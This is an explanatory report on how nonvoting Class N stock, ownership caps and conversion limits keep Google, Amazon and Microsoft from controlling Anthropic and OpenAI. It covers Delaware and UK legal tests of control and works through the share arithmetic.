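# Nonvoting and capped stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI as barriers to control by Google, Amazon and Microsoft

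## Ownership, votes and control in a company

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are two of the leading developers of artificial intelligence. Both have taken very large sums from companies that sell cloud computing, the rented data-center capacity on which AI models train and run. Google and Amazon together own more than a quarter of Anthropic, and Microsoft has long been among the largest owners of OpenAI. All three are strategic investors, meaning that they also do business with the lab they partly own or compete with it. None of them controls its lab in the ordinary legal sense, because a company can sell an ownership stake without the votes that usually come with it.

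When Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google held 13.4% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*). At the offering price of $83 a share, Amazon's stake of about 1.94 billion shares was worth about $161 billion, and Google's stake was worth about $147 billion. Both companies held only nonvoting Class N stock. The 1.127 billion shares in the public offering (Anthropic, 2026) were Class A stock, which carries one vote per share.

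By early 2025, Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI and was its largest investor, according to *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by the Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's merger regulator. But Microsoft had no right to appoint an OpenAI director.

### What a share carries

A share normally gives its owner a claim on the company's value. The owner receives part of any dividend and part of the price if someone buys the company, and can sell the share on the market in the meantime. The owner can also vote in the election of directors and on a few fundamental steps, chiefly a merger, a sale of substantially all the assets, or a change to the charter, the founding document that sets out the company's classes of stock and their rights.

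A company can separate a share's voting rights from its economic rights. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both Delaware companies, and under the Delaware Code each share has one vote unless the charter provides otherwise. Section 151, in the Code's *Subchapter V. Stock and Dividends*, allows classes of stock with full, limited or no voting powers. A nonvoting share can therefore carry the same economic rights as an ordinary share. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its listing, Class A and Class N stock have identical rights except on voting and conversion.

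Under Delaware law, even a nonvoting class of stock gets its own vote on charter changes that would harm its powers, preferences or special rights. The courts have read this exception narrowly. When Fox Corporation changed its charter to limit lawsuits against its officers, some holders of its nonvoting stock argued that they should have had a separate vote. The Delaware Supreme Court (2024) disagreed, reasoning that the ability to sue for carelessness is an attribute of the company's stock, not a special right of one class. Nonvoting holders probably can't block much through this exception.

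### Why control follows the board

Under section 141, in the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, a company's board of directors, rather than its stockholders, manages the business or directs those who do. The board typically picks the chief executive, approves large spending, decides whether to issue new shares and negotiates mergers. Under section 251, a merger also needs the support of a majority of the outstanding stock entitled to vote, but stockholders can only accept or reject the agreement the board has negotiated. An investor who wants to decide what the company does, and not only block its decisions, therefore needs the directors' support.

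Holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually get them. They can win every seat, and in most companies they can also remove a sitting director without giving a reason. (Where directors serve staggered terms, the default rule allows removal only for cause.)

A charter can also let a particular class of stock elect directors, regardless of what that stock is worth. Anthropic created such a class for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trust's stock has no claim on Anthropic's value but generally elects a majority of the board. Google and Amazon hold very valuable stakes but have no board seats.

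### An example with 100 shares

A hypothetical company has 100 shares with one vote each. One investor holds 28, about the percentage of Anthropic that Amazon and Google hold together. The other 72 shares belong to 72 people with one share each.

If everyone votes, the holders of the other 72 shares can outvote the investor with 28. But small shareholders often don't vote. If only 27 of those 72 shares are voted, the investor has 28 of the 55 votes cast, a majority, and can choose the whole board. The investor's portion of the vote can be even larger if fewer shareholders take part. The Delaware Code's *§ 216. Quorum and required vote for stock corporations* (2023) lets a company set the quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid meeting, as low as one-third of the voting shares. Here that is 34 shares, and the investor could hold 28 of them.

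A merger, by contrast, needs a majority of all voting shares, not only of those that are voted. The investor is 23 votes short of the necessary 51, so it cannot approve a merger alone, but it can make approval harder. If it opposes a deal, 51 of the other 72 holders must vote in favor, so the deal fails if 22 or more of them don't vote.

Now make the investor's 28 shares nonvoting, and suppose that one of the other owners is a founder with 30 shares.

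| | The 28 shares vote | The 28 shares do not vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investor's share of the value | 28% | 28% |
| Investor's share of the votes | 28% | 0% |
| Weight of each other share | 1 vote in 100 | 1 vote in 72 |
| Founder's share of the votes | 30% | 41.7% |
| Shares needed for a majority of all votes | 51 | 37 |

The investor still has the same amount of money in the company, but its voting weight has passed to the other shareholders in proportion to their holdings, so each remaining vote counts for about 39% more. The founder now needs 7 more votes for a majority instead of 21.

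Nonvoting stock keeps the investor who holds it from voting, but on its own it makes the company easier for anyone else to take over, because a majority requires fewer shares. To take control of this company, an outsider has to buy 37 shares instead of 51. Anthropic has dealt with this by giving its co-founders a single share that always carries 50.1% of the general vote, however many other shares exist. Class A holders divide the remaining 49.9%.

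The change need not be permanent either. Delaware law lets a company make one class of stock convertible into another when a specified event occurs. If the investor's 28 shares became voting shares again, the figures in the left-hand column would once more apply.

### Why a lab might want the money without the votes

Anthropic and OpenAI Group PBC, the company in which Microsoft holds its stake, are both public benefit corporations (PBCs). A nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation oversees OpenAI Group PBC. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, a PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit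 of humanity".

This duty is fairly weak. Directors satisfy it if their decision is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Only stockholders, not others affected by the company, can sue to enforce the balance, and they must hold at least 2% of the outstanding shares or, in a listed company, at least $2 million worth if that is less. At Anthropic's offering price, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. The threshold is based on outstanding shares rather than votes, so Google and Amazon would seem to meet it comfortably.

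Because the directors have so much discretion, it matters a lot who they are. A cloud company with a quarter of the votes could help elect directors who, without breaking any rule, favor its cloud business or go easy on its competing models. In a prospectus passage that Lichtenberg quotes, Anthropic acknowledges that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". But the lab needs cash and chips, and these companies have both. Amazon has put about $18 billion into Anthropic and Google about $33 billion. Nonvoting stock lets the lab take the money and leave the choice of directors with people it trusts more. Before the listing, The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* described power as resting with the founders and the trust, however much stock an outside investor buys.

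An investor that gives up votes still keeps all of the financial gain, and it may avoid some legal trouble, since US merger filing rules for share purchases depend on voting securities. Microsoft also took nonvoting stock when it rescued Apple in 1997.

PBC status also changes directors' duties when someone offers to buy control. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company who sell control must seek the highest price reasonably available, a rule known as *Revlon* after a 1986 case. On July 29, 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery held for the first time in a written decision that PBC directors have no such obligation (Greco and Guarnera, 2026, *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*). A lab's board could therefore reject the highest bid because the bidder would damage the mission.

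The facts of that case make the ruling less reassuring. MPower Financing, a PBC, was running short of cash in early 2025. Two of its existing lenders offered new financing that would raise their combined holding from about 25% of the common stock to nearly 85%. A committee of independent directors accepted after taking advice and checking the market for alternatives. Other stockholders sued and lost. They had conceded that the committee was disinterested and challenged only its efforts on price. So the same latitude that lets a PBC's board refuse a buyer also protected a board that gave control to existing investors when the company badly needed their money.

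### How the law defines control

UK merger law recognizes three levels of control, all of which the CMA sets out in its guidance on mergers.

| Level | What the holder can do | Typical case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Material influence | Materially influence the company's commercial policy | More than 25% of the votes, or a smaller stake combined with board seats or the company's dependence on the holder |
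| De facto control | Determine that policy without a majority of the votes | In practice, more than half of the votes actually cast at meetings |
| Legal control (a "controlling interest") | Outvote all other holders together | More than 50% of the voting rights |

The 25% figure comes from the special resolution, which UK companies need for certain major decisions. It requires a 75% majority, so anyone with more than 25% of the votes can block it. Below 25%, the CMA looks for other factors as well, and it has only rarely found material influence below 15%. The investor with 28 voting shares would almost automatically pass the first level, and would have de facto control if the small holders consistently didn't vote.

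Taking away the investor's votes removes both of those grounds, but the CMA could still find material influence, which can also come from a loan or a supply contract. The CMA gives the example of a company that must buy an important input from its investor, cannot easily find it elsewhere, and could face a threat to cut it off. For an AI lab, that input would most obviously be computing capacity. The dependence must give the investor the ability to influence the company's strategic decisions, but the investor need not have used that ability.

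The CMA concedes that no "bright line" separates material influence from de facto control, which leaves it considerable discretion. An investor that moves from one level to the next can face a new review if the deal also meets separate thresholds for size or market share. The tests may change, as the UK government said in October 2025 that it would consult on legislation to make them more predictable, according to the law firm Ashurst.

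Delaware's concept of a controlling stockholder helps determine when a large holder owes duties to the other stockholders and how closely a judge will examine that holder's dealings with the company. It does not determine whether a merger may go ahead. Traditionally, a stockholder was controlling if it had more than 50% of the votes or actually exercised control over the company's business affairs. Faegre Drinker (2026), another law firm, traces this test to a 1994 case, *Kahn v. Lynch*.

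A shareholder with a small stake could still control a company. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) recounts the 1939 case of Charles Guth, who claimed that the board of his company, Loft, had allowed him to develop Pepsi-Cola for himself. The court found any such approval ineffective because Guth controlled Loft. He held about 11% of the stock and was also the company's president and chairman. *How to Evaluate Non-Majority Control* (2025) reports that some later judges quickly dismissed claims that a minority holder had control, while others continued to weigh every source of influence. It also describes how criticism of the broader approach led the legislature to intervene.

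The governor signed the resulting amendments to section 144 of the corporation law on March 25, 2025. Under the new definition in the Delaware Code, a person is a controlling stockholder, counting affiliates and associates, in any of these cases:

- it owns or controls a majority of the voting power in the election of directors, or of those directors who hold a majority of the board's votes;
- it has the right, by contract or otherwise, to have nominees of its own choosing elected to a majority of the board;
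- it has power equivalent to a majority holder's, through at least one-third of the voting power *and* the power to exercise managerial authority over the business.

Guth would fail this test with his 11%. The investor with 28 voting shares would also fail, even in a year when low turnout let it choose every director, unless it had a contractual right to a majority of the board. An investor with no votes could pass only through that contractual right, since the other two routes depend on voting power. The definition does not include financial dependence, which can matter a great deal in the UK.

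The scope of the new definition is disputed. It applies "for purposes of this section", and section 144 mainly shields transactions from challenge when a company has followed certain approval procedures. A group of professors has argued that the older judge-made definition of a controller still applies outside that section. Mirvis (2025), a practicing lawyer who also teaches at New York University, called that claim "jaw-dropping". If the professors are right, someone could still argue in Delaware that a cloud company with no votes controls a lab in fact.

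For Anthropic and OpenAI, the two questions are whether Google, Amazon or Microsoft can turn its own stake into control of the lab, and whether those stakes help stop someone else from buying it.

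## Anthropic's nonvoting shares

Google and Amazon built their stakes in Anthropic over about four years, through loans as well as share purchases. Class N stock is the latest form of those holdings. Anthropic was selling nonvoting stock well before it listed.

### How the stakes grew

The Financial Times reported in February 2023 that Google had paid about $300 million for roughly 10% of Anthropic. Amazon followed that September by buying convertible notes, which are loans that the holder can later turn into shares on agreed terms. As a lender, Amazon had no vote. A reader's comment on the 2024 blog post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* lists Amazon's early installments.

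Amazon can convert its early loans to Anthropic into stock at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the loan, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). At the offering price of $83, each dollar lent was worth about $40 in stock at the lower conversion price and about $16 at the higher one.

The largest sums came in 2026. Google's financing agreement that year included $30 billion that the company can tie to revenue targets, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. The last row for each company in the table below uses Lichtenberg's figures from the final prospectus.

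| Date | Investor | Investment or disclosure | Stake, where reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reported February 2023 | Google | About $300 million | About 10% |
| May 2023 | Google | Part of a $450 million round with other investors | |
| September 2023 | Amazon | $1.25 billion | |
| March 2024 | Amazon | $2.75 billion | |
| By November 2024 | Amazon | About $4 billion more, for a total of about $8 billion | |
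| Reported March 2025 | Google | Court filings | 14% |
| April 2026 | Google | $10 billion at once, up to $30 billion more on conditions | |
| November 2026 | Google | $10 billion at the listing, for a total of about $33 billion | 13.4% |
| November 2026 | Amazon | No purchase at the listing; total of about $18 billion | 14.6% |

Google's percentage stake in Anthropic has barely changed since early 2025, even though Google has put in most of its money since then, because the share price has risen. Its first $300 million bought about a tenth of the company, while the $10 billion it invested at the listing bought about 120 million shares, or 0.9%. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that this last purchase counted toward Google's earlier commitment, leaving another $10 billion that Anthropic can still request if it meets the conditions.

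The final percentages are slightly lower than the 14.7% and 13.7% that Anthropic projected two days before trading began. Anthropic then sold more shares to the public than planned, at a higher price. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026), Google receives 135,135,135 shares for its $10 billion, at an assumed $74 each. The final figures exclude the extra shares that the underwriters bought, which reduce each stake by less than 0.2 percentage points. They also exclude a large block of Amazon's notes that Amazon currently can't convert because of a contractual limit.

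### No votes before the listing

According to court filings that the New York Times reported in March 2025, Google owned 14% of Anthropic and could own at most 15%. It had no voting rights, no board seat and no board observer. An observer attends directors' meetings without a vote but hears what the directors are planning, which would be useful to a company with a competing model.

Amazon was in a similar position. In an April 2026 filing it valued its holding at roughly $74 billion, Fortune (2026) reported. Of this, $42.2 billion was in convertible notes and $32 billion in nonvoting preferred stock. (Preferred stock usually has a claim ahead of common stock if someone buys the company or it fails.)

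Anthropic's charter provided for "Non-Voting Preferred Stock" by June 2024 at the latest. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a blog post, describes a copy obtained from the State of Delaware that month. Some shares in the Series C funding round carried votes and others did not, so Anthropic seems to have decided voting rights investor by investor rather than round by round.

Under that charter, stockholders could change the powers of the Long-Term Benefit Trust if they reached a very large majority and 75% of the board agreed. From November 2025, they could reach that majority with either 85% of the voting power or separate majorities of the founders' stock and of two groups of preferred stock. Both calculations left out the nonvoting preferred stock, so Google and Amazon could neither help other investors weaken the trust nor protect it. An investor with more than 15% of the votes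 could have blocked the 85% route.

The two companies also had no say over the one board seat that preferred investors filled. Shortly before the listing, common stockholders elected two of the seven directors, holders of *voting* preferred stock elected one, and the trust elected four, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That seat no longer exists. Stockholders now use a general vote to elect all three directors whom the trust does not choose.

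### What Class N stock carries

Google's and Amazon's shares became Class N stock when Anthropic listed. If Anthropic pays a dividend or someone buys the whole company, a Class N share receives as much as a Class A share. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of Class N as "primarily strategic business partners".

Companies other than Google and Amazon also hold nonvoting stock in Anthropic. Alongside the public offering, Anthropic sold $26 billion of stock privately to Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners. Zinner reports that all seven received Class N shares, so Microsoft now owns nonvoting stock in Anthropic as well as its stake in OpenAI. Anthropic also put 846.8 million Class N shares into its Public Benefit Fund.

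Class N holders have no vote "except as otherwise required by law". They do not vote for directors, and they generally have no vote on a merger or a sale of the company. The main exception is the class vote under section 242(b)(2) of Delaware's corporation law, which the Fox case narrowed. It applies to three kinds of charter amendment:

- one that changes how many shares of the class the company may issue, unless the charter opts out of this vote;
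- one that changes the par value of the shares, a nominal figure with little practical meaning;
- one that alters the powers, preferences or special rights of the class for the worse.

An amendment that cut the Class N dividend below the Class A dividend would qualify, and one that removed the right to convert to voting stock on a sale very likely would too. An amendment that strengthened the trust or the founders probably would not, because their powers are not rights of Class N stock.

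If such a vote took place, Google and Amazon could probably decide it together. Together they own about 3.7 billion Class N shares, while the Public Benefit Fund and the other buyers in the private sale own about 1 billion. On those figures, neither company has a majority of the class alone. They could use the vote only to stop Anthropic from making their stock worse, not to choose a director or change the company's plans.

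Class N stock generally converts into Class A stock when the holder sells or transfers it to an unaffiliated third party. A transfer from one Amazon company to another would not trigger this conversion. Amazon has no votes from its 1.94 billion shares, but an unaffiliated buyer would get one vote for each share it bought.

This rule probably also helps Amazon and Google get a full price for their shares. The public market is for Class A stock, and buyers might want a discount on a share that could never carry a vote. Class N stock becomes Class A when they buy it, so they have no reason to ask for one. Class A stock cannot convert to Class N.

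### Who votes instead

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, which Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Three of them have no economic value and exist only for their votes.

| Class | Holders | Claim on the company's value | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | Yes | One per share; together 49.9% of the general vote |
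| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Certain limited matters only |
| F | Founder LLC, a company organized by the seven co-founders (one share) | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| N | Amazon, Google, other business partners and the Public Benefit Fund | Same as Class A | None, except where the law requires it |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | None | Generally elects four of the seven directors; no general vote |

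The founders' share makes Google's and Amazon's lack of votes less important than it looks. If every Class N share carried one vote, like a Class A share, Amazon would have about 7% of the general vote and Google slightly less, because all the ordinary shares together would still have only 49.9%. The founders could outvote all other shareholders combined. Anthropic likewise warns its public investors that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

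The co-founders also own about 1.67 billion Class A shares, or 12.6% of the company, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Amazon and Google each own more, but the founders' shares count for more than 12.6% of the vote because Class N holders do not vote. Together with the Class F share, those shares give the founders close to 60% of the general vote.

Not having votes would matter much more to Google and Amazon if the founders fell out or left. If most of the co-founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the Class A holders. The share ceases to exist once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven co-founders for 90 days. In both cases the Class A holders decide the general vote, in which Google and Amazon have no votes because they hold Class N stock. If their stock carried votes, they would then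 have about 28% of the total, and a larger share of the votes cast if many small shareholders did not vote.

Even then, the general vote would fill only three of the seven board seats. The trust's share has no expiry date, and the trust's powers have grown. In 2023 it was due to choose one of five directors at first and eventually three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

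Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' support. The strategic investors have no part in that process. Google also could not easily gain influence by hiring Anthropic's staff, because employees lose their Class E stock if they join a competitor.

Two charities that own Anthropic stock have given Dario Amodei, the chief executive, irrevocable proxies, which permanently authorize him to vote their shares. Rijo found the agreements among the exhibits to the company's registration statement. These proxies add to Amodei's power, whereas nobody can vote Class N stock.

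### Microsoft's nonvoting Apple stock

Many technology companies have shares with unequal votes. Of the 31 that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Founders usually want this structure to protect themselves from public shareholders. Class N stock instead takes the vote from business partners and leaves public shareholders with theirs.

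Lichtenberg points to a closer precedent, Microsoft's rescue of Apple in 1997. Apple was losing money heavily, and that August Microsoft bought $150 million of its nonvoting preferred stock. The two companies also agreed to license each other's patents, and Microsoft promised to keep making Office for Apple's computers for five years. Microsoft competed with Apple in operating systems but also supplied software that Apple badly needed. Amazon and Google similarly compete with Anthropic while supplying it with computing capacity.

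Microsoft's terms at Apple were much looser, though. According to Apple's annual reports, Microsoft could exchange its preferred stock for voting common stock from August 2000, and it had exchanged all of it by the end of Apple's 2001 financial year. Microsoft therefore only had to wait three years to become a voting shareholder. Waiting doesn't give Google and Amazon votes, because their Class N stock generally becomes voting stock only when someone else owns it.

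Microsoft's stake was also far smaller, at roughly 5% of Apple after the exchange. A stake that size could not have given it control even with full voting rights, so the case is a precedent for the legal form of Class N stock but weak evidence that such stock prevents control.

### Why each side may prefer it this way

Anthropic's stated reasons mostly concern its governance as a whole. It says in its registration statement that it set up the trust to help ensure that the company balances its goals responsibly as a public benefit corporation. It also warns investors that its relationships with Amazon, Google and Microsoft create conflicts of interest that are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Keeping votes away from these companies is an obvious response, but it is still an inference that Anthropic created Class N stock for this purpose.

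Anthropic probably also chose nonvoting stock because several of its suppliers compete with one another. If Amazon had votes and Google did not, Google might worry about what its rival could learn or influence, and might be less willing to supply its own chips. Giving every strategic investor the same nonvoting stock avoids that dispute. It also lets Anthropic raise money from suppliers without negotiating over votes each time, as it did with all seven buyers in November 2026.

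Holding nonvoting shares may give Amazon and Google an accounting advantage. Under US accounting rules, an investor with 20% or more of a company's *voting* stock is presumed to have significant influence over it. Such an investor normally records its portion of the company's profits and losses, rather than changes in the value of its shares. Amazon would own 23.6% of Anthropic if it converted all of its notes, but none of that stock would carry votes.

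The accounting treatment can make a large difference to the gains a company records. From January to September 2026, Amazon recorded gains of $62.9 billion on its private investments, most of them from Anthropic. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has reported an unrealized gain of $117 billion on its stake. These figures, which Lichtenberg also reports, do not show that either company gave up votes to get that treatment.

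Nonvoting stock also has a smaller benefit under securities law. An owner of more than 10% of a listed company's voting stock must generally report its trades within two business days and hand over any profit from buying and selling the stock within a six-month period. Nonvoting stock generally does not count toward that 10%, so Amazon and Google may find it easier to trade their shares.

The simplest explanation may be that votes would add little to what the two companies already have. They can sell their shares at the public price, and their contracts with Anthropic give them powers that no ordinary shareholder has. Zinner notes that suppliers' agreements govern when Anthropic can draw financing, which delivery milestones release payments, and what happens if it does not pay rent, but cautions that having such rights does not mean any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

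## Ownership caps and limits on converting debt into shares

Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon also limit the size of their stakes. An ownership cap prevents Google from owning more than a set percentage of Anthropic. A conversion limit prevents Amazon from converting its loans into shares if that would push its stake above a set percentage. Both limits apply to nonvoting stock. They would matter most if that stock ever gained votes, because they affect how many votes each company would have.

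### Google's cap

The 15% cap on Google's stake in Anthropic dates from 2023, according to Thurrott's *Google Quietly Acquired 14 Percent of Anthropic*. The cap became public two years later through the US government's search case against Google. The court documents were redacted, but Anthropic's lawyers sent the New York Times an unredacted copy, as Siegler recounts in *The Curious Case of Amazon's Anthropic Stake*. DatacenterDynamics reported that Google planned to invest another $750 million in September 2025 through convertible debt, which would have raised its stake from 14% to the cap.

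The cap remained in place after the much larger investments of 2026. Fortune still reported it as 15% in June, two months after Google committed up to $40 billion more. The financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026) reports in *Adding it Up* that the cap is 14.99% in Anthropic's November prospectus.

Google's $40 billion commitment appears too large for its cap. At Anthropic's June valuation of $965 billion, spending the whole amount would have bought about 4% of the company, but Google was only about one percentage point below the limit.

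The contract caps how much of Anthropic Google can own, but not how much money Google can put in. According to EconoTimes, if Google's $10 billion purchase at the listing had taken it over the cap, Google would have received fewer shares and provided the rest of the money through a rollover note, a loan that carries the unconverted amount forward.

Google received 120,481,927 shares, the full number that $10 billion buys at $83, according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, so it didn't need the rollover note. Anthropic also issued about 1.15 billion new shares to other buyers in the listing, which diluted Google's stake to 13.4%. Without those buyers, the same purchase would have put Google at about 14.7%, just under its cap.

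How much more Google could buy depends on whether the 14.99% cap is based on outstanding shares, which already exist, or on a fully diluted count. A fully diluted count also includes shares that the company may have to issue later, for example when employees exercise stock options or lenders convert their notes. If the cap uses outstanding shares, Google could buy about 243 million new shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price. That would cover the $10 billion that Anthropic can still request. If it uses the widest count the prospectus supports, Google could buy about $92 billion worth.

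Neither Fortune nor Cape Fear Advisors specifies which count applies, or whether it includes shares held by Google's affiliates. Contracts like this usually count affiliates' shares, since otherwise an investor could avoid the cap by buying through a sister company.

The reason for choosing 14.99% is also guesswork. The figure could have been attractive because it is just below the CMA's rough 15% floor for material influence, or because a Delaware law restricts some mergers with a holder of 15% or more of a company's *voting* stock.

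Because the cap is a contract term, Google and Anthropic can presumably agree to raise it without asking stockholders to change the charter. The cap therefore protects Anthropic if Google wants more stock than Anthropic wants to sell, but much less if Anthropic runs short of money and its board wants Google to buy more, as happened with MPower Financing and its lenders.

### Amazon's notes, step by step

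Google's Anthropic notes have already converted into stock, so its 13.4% stake is its whole current position. Amazon holds all the Anthropic notes still outstanding, as Cape Fear Advisors points out, in addition to its 14.6% stake.

Just before the listing, Amazon's notes had a principal of $6.2 billion and could convert into 1,840,444,962 Class N shares, at an average of about $3.37 each. Given the two reported conversion prices of about $2.09 and $5.05, that average suggests that roughly $2.2 billion of the debt converts at the lower price and $4.0 billion at the higher one. The second amount matches the roughly $4 billion that Amazon added in late 2024. Amazon had lent about $8 billion by then, so it had presumably converted the other $1.8 billion into preferred stock before the listing.

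This split is an estimate because the reported prices are rounded. Rijo found that Anthropic also blacked out several conversion prices in the contracts it published in October 2026.

The conversion works as follows:

1. Amazon lent the money in 2023 and 2024 on terms that fixed the price at which each loan could become stock.
2. When Anthropic listed, notes worth 292,768,653 shares converted.
3. The notes for the other 1,547,676,309 shares became rollover notes.
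4. At the end of each quarter, more of these notes convert if there is room under the 12% limit.
5. Anthropic repays in cash whatever has not converted by the time the notes mature.

Because the notes convert at a fixed price, they become more valuable as Anthropic's share price rises. The seven companies that bought stock privately at the listing had promised fixed dollar amounts, so a higher price meant fewer shares for them. When Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the $74 midpoint of its expected range, those buyers received about 38 million fewer shares for the same $26 billion. Amazon's claim stayed at 1.84 billion shares, and its value rose by about $16.6 billion to $152.8 billion, Cape Fear Advisors calculates.

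Amazon also has some protection against a fall in Anthropic's share price. The rollover notes convert at the lowest of three prices: the original conversion price, the offering price, and a 10-day average of the market price. The original price is by far the lowest for now, since Anthropic's shares would have to fall by about 94% from $83 to reach $5.05, and further to reach $2.09. If they fell below those prices, the same debt would convert into more shares, and a firm limit on conversion would matter a great deal to the other owners.

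### From 1.94 billion shares to 3.48 billion

Amazon owns about 1.94 billion shares. This figure is easy to confuse with the about 1.84 billion shares that its notes gave it a claim to. The two figures overlap only in the 293 million shares that came from notes at the listing.

| | Shares (millions) |
| --- | --- |
| From Amazon's preferred stock, converted at the listing | 1,643.7 |
| From notes converted at the listing | 292.8 |
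| **Amazon's shares after the listing** | **1,936.5** |
| From notes not yet converted | 1,547.7 |
| **Amazon's shares after full conversion** | **3,484.1** |

Anthropic had about 13.22 billion shares outstanding after the offering and the private sale, so Amazon's 1.94 billion are 14.6% of the company. Converting the rest of the notes would create 1.55 billion *new* shares and raise the total to about 14.77 billion. Amazon's 3.48 billion would then be 23.6%. (Dividing by the old total would give 26.4%, which is too high because it leaves out the shares that the conversion itself creates.)

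Amazon's conversion would shrink every other owner's stake by about a tenth. Google's would fall from 13.4% to 12.0%, further below its own cap, and Google and Amazon together would own 35.6%. If Google's cap is calculated from outstanding shares, the conversion would also more than double the number of new shares Google could buy.

### How Amazon can own 14.6% under a 12% limit

According to Lichtenberg, Amazon's notes can convert into shares only while its stake in Anthropic stays at or below 12%. But Amazon owns 14.6%, and some of its notes converted anyway.

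Amazon's preferred stock alone became 1.64 billion shares, or 12.7% of the company, not including the shares from the notes. If the 12% limit used outstanding shares and counted all of Amazon's stock, none of the notes could have converted. The 12% limit and the 14.6% figure must therefore be based on different share counts.

The prospectus allows several:

| Shares counted | Total (billions) | Amazon's shares now | Google's shares now |
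| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outstanding, without those in the Public Benefit Fund | 12.4 | 15.7% | 14.3% |
| All outstanding | 13.2 | 14.6% | 13.4% |
| Outstanding, plus options, staff awards, Amazon's notes and other shares that Anthropic may issue | 18.1 | 10.7% | 9.8% |

The first count exists because a subsidiary of Anthropic holds the fund's shares, which are legally outstanding but which accountants don't count. Cape Fear Advisors calculated the 18.1 billion total by adding up the items that Anthropic lists.

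Amazon's percentage crosses 12% between the second count and the third. If its notes converted right up to the limit and all of its 1.94 billion shares count toward it, the limit is based on a total of about 16.1 billion shares. Subtracting Amazon's remaining notes from the widest count leaves about 16.6 billion, which is close but not an exact match. The most likely explanation is that the limit uses a diluted count that excludes those notes and a few smaller items. It could also exclude some of Amazon's shares. Either way, a 14.6% stake in the outstanding stock is compatible with the limit.

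### Who the 12% limit protects

Anthropic's prospectus describes the 12% limit as one that "Amazon has elected not to waive". The limit therefore held at the listing because Amazon chose to keep it. Since Amazon can lift the limit whenever it likes, the limit protects Amazon and does little to restrain it.

The wording suggests that Amazon can act alone, since it would be odd to describe the outcome as Amazon's decision if Anthropic's refusal had been the obstacle. It doesn't quite prove this, because a waiver might also need Anthropic's consent.

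Limits like this are common in convertible notes, often for the lender's benefit. Many cap the lender's stake at 4.99% or 9.99%, below the levels at which owners of voting stock must report their holdings or trades. The lender can often raise the cap by giving notice. Amazon's stock has no votes, so its limit probably has a different purpose, but a limit controlled by the holder would not be unusual.

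Amazon may have left about $128 billion of stock unconverted partly for accounting reasons. It records changes in the notes' value in other comprehensive income, outside its profit, whereas gains and losses on listed shares normally count toward profit. If Amazon converted everything, a 10% move in Anthropic's share price would raise or lower Amazon's pre-tax profit by about $13 billion on these shares alone. Keeping the notes also leaves Amazon a creditor for that part of its investment, with a claim ahead of stockholders if Anthropic fails. That claim is worth much less than the stock the notes can become, because the original loans were comparatively small.

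Anthropic's accounts would look better if Amazon converted its notes, though Anthropic may still prefer that Amazon own less of the company. Anthropic records the notes as a debt at their current value, so its reported results get worse as its shares become more valuable. This produced a charge of $94.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

### How room to convert reopens

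The number of shares a percentage cap allows changes with the total share count. When the underwriters bought extra stock, Anthropic issued 147 million additional shares. Zinner notes that this slightly diluted both Amazon and Google. Amazon's stake fell from 14.6% to 14.5% of the outstanding stock. If the share count used for the 12% limit grew by that amount, Amazon gained room to convert notes into about 20 million more shares, worth about $1.7 billion at the offering price. The next conversion date is the end of December 2026.

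In general, for every 1,000 new shares Anthropic issues to others, Amazon could convert notes into about 136 more shares. This is more than 12% of 1,000 because Amazon's converted shares also increase the total. Shares issued to employees might not allow more conversion, since a diluted share count may already include them.

This route is slow because Anthropic would have to issue about 11.3 billion more shares to others, nearly doubling the number outstanding, before all the remaining notes could convert within the limit.

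Amazon can make room under the 12% limit much faster by selling shares. Each share it sells to an outsider lets it convert notes into about 1.14 new shares. By selling about 1.36 billion shares in stages, worth about $113 billion at the offering price, it could convert every remaining note without going over the limit and finish with about 2.1 billion shares, slightly more than it has now. The limit therefore restricts how much stock Amazon holds at any one time, but doesn't cap the total it can eventually get from its notes.

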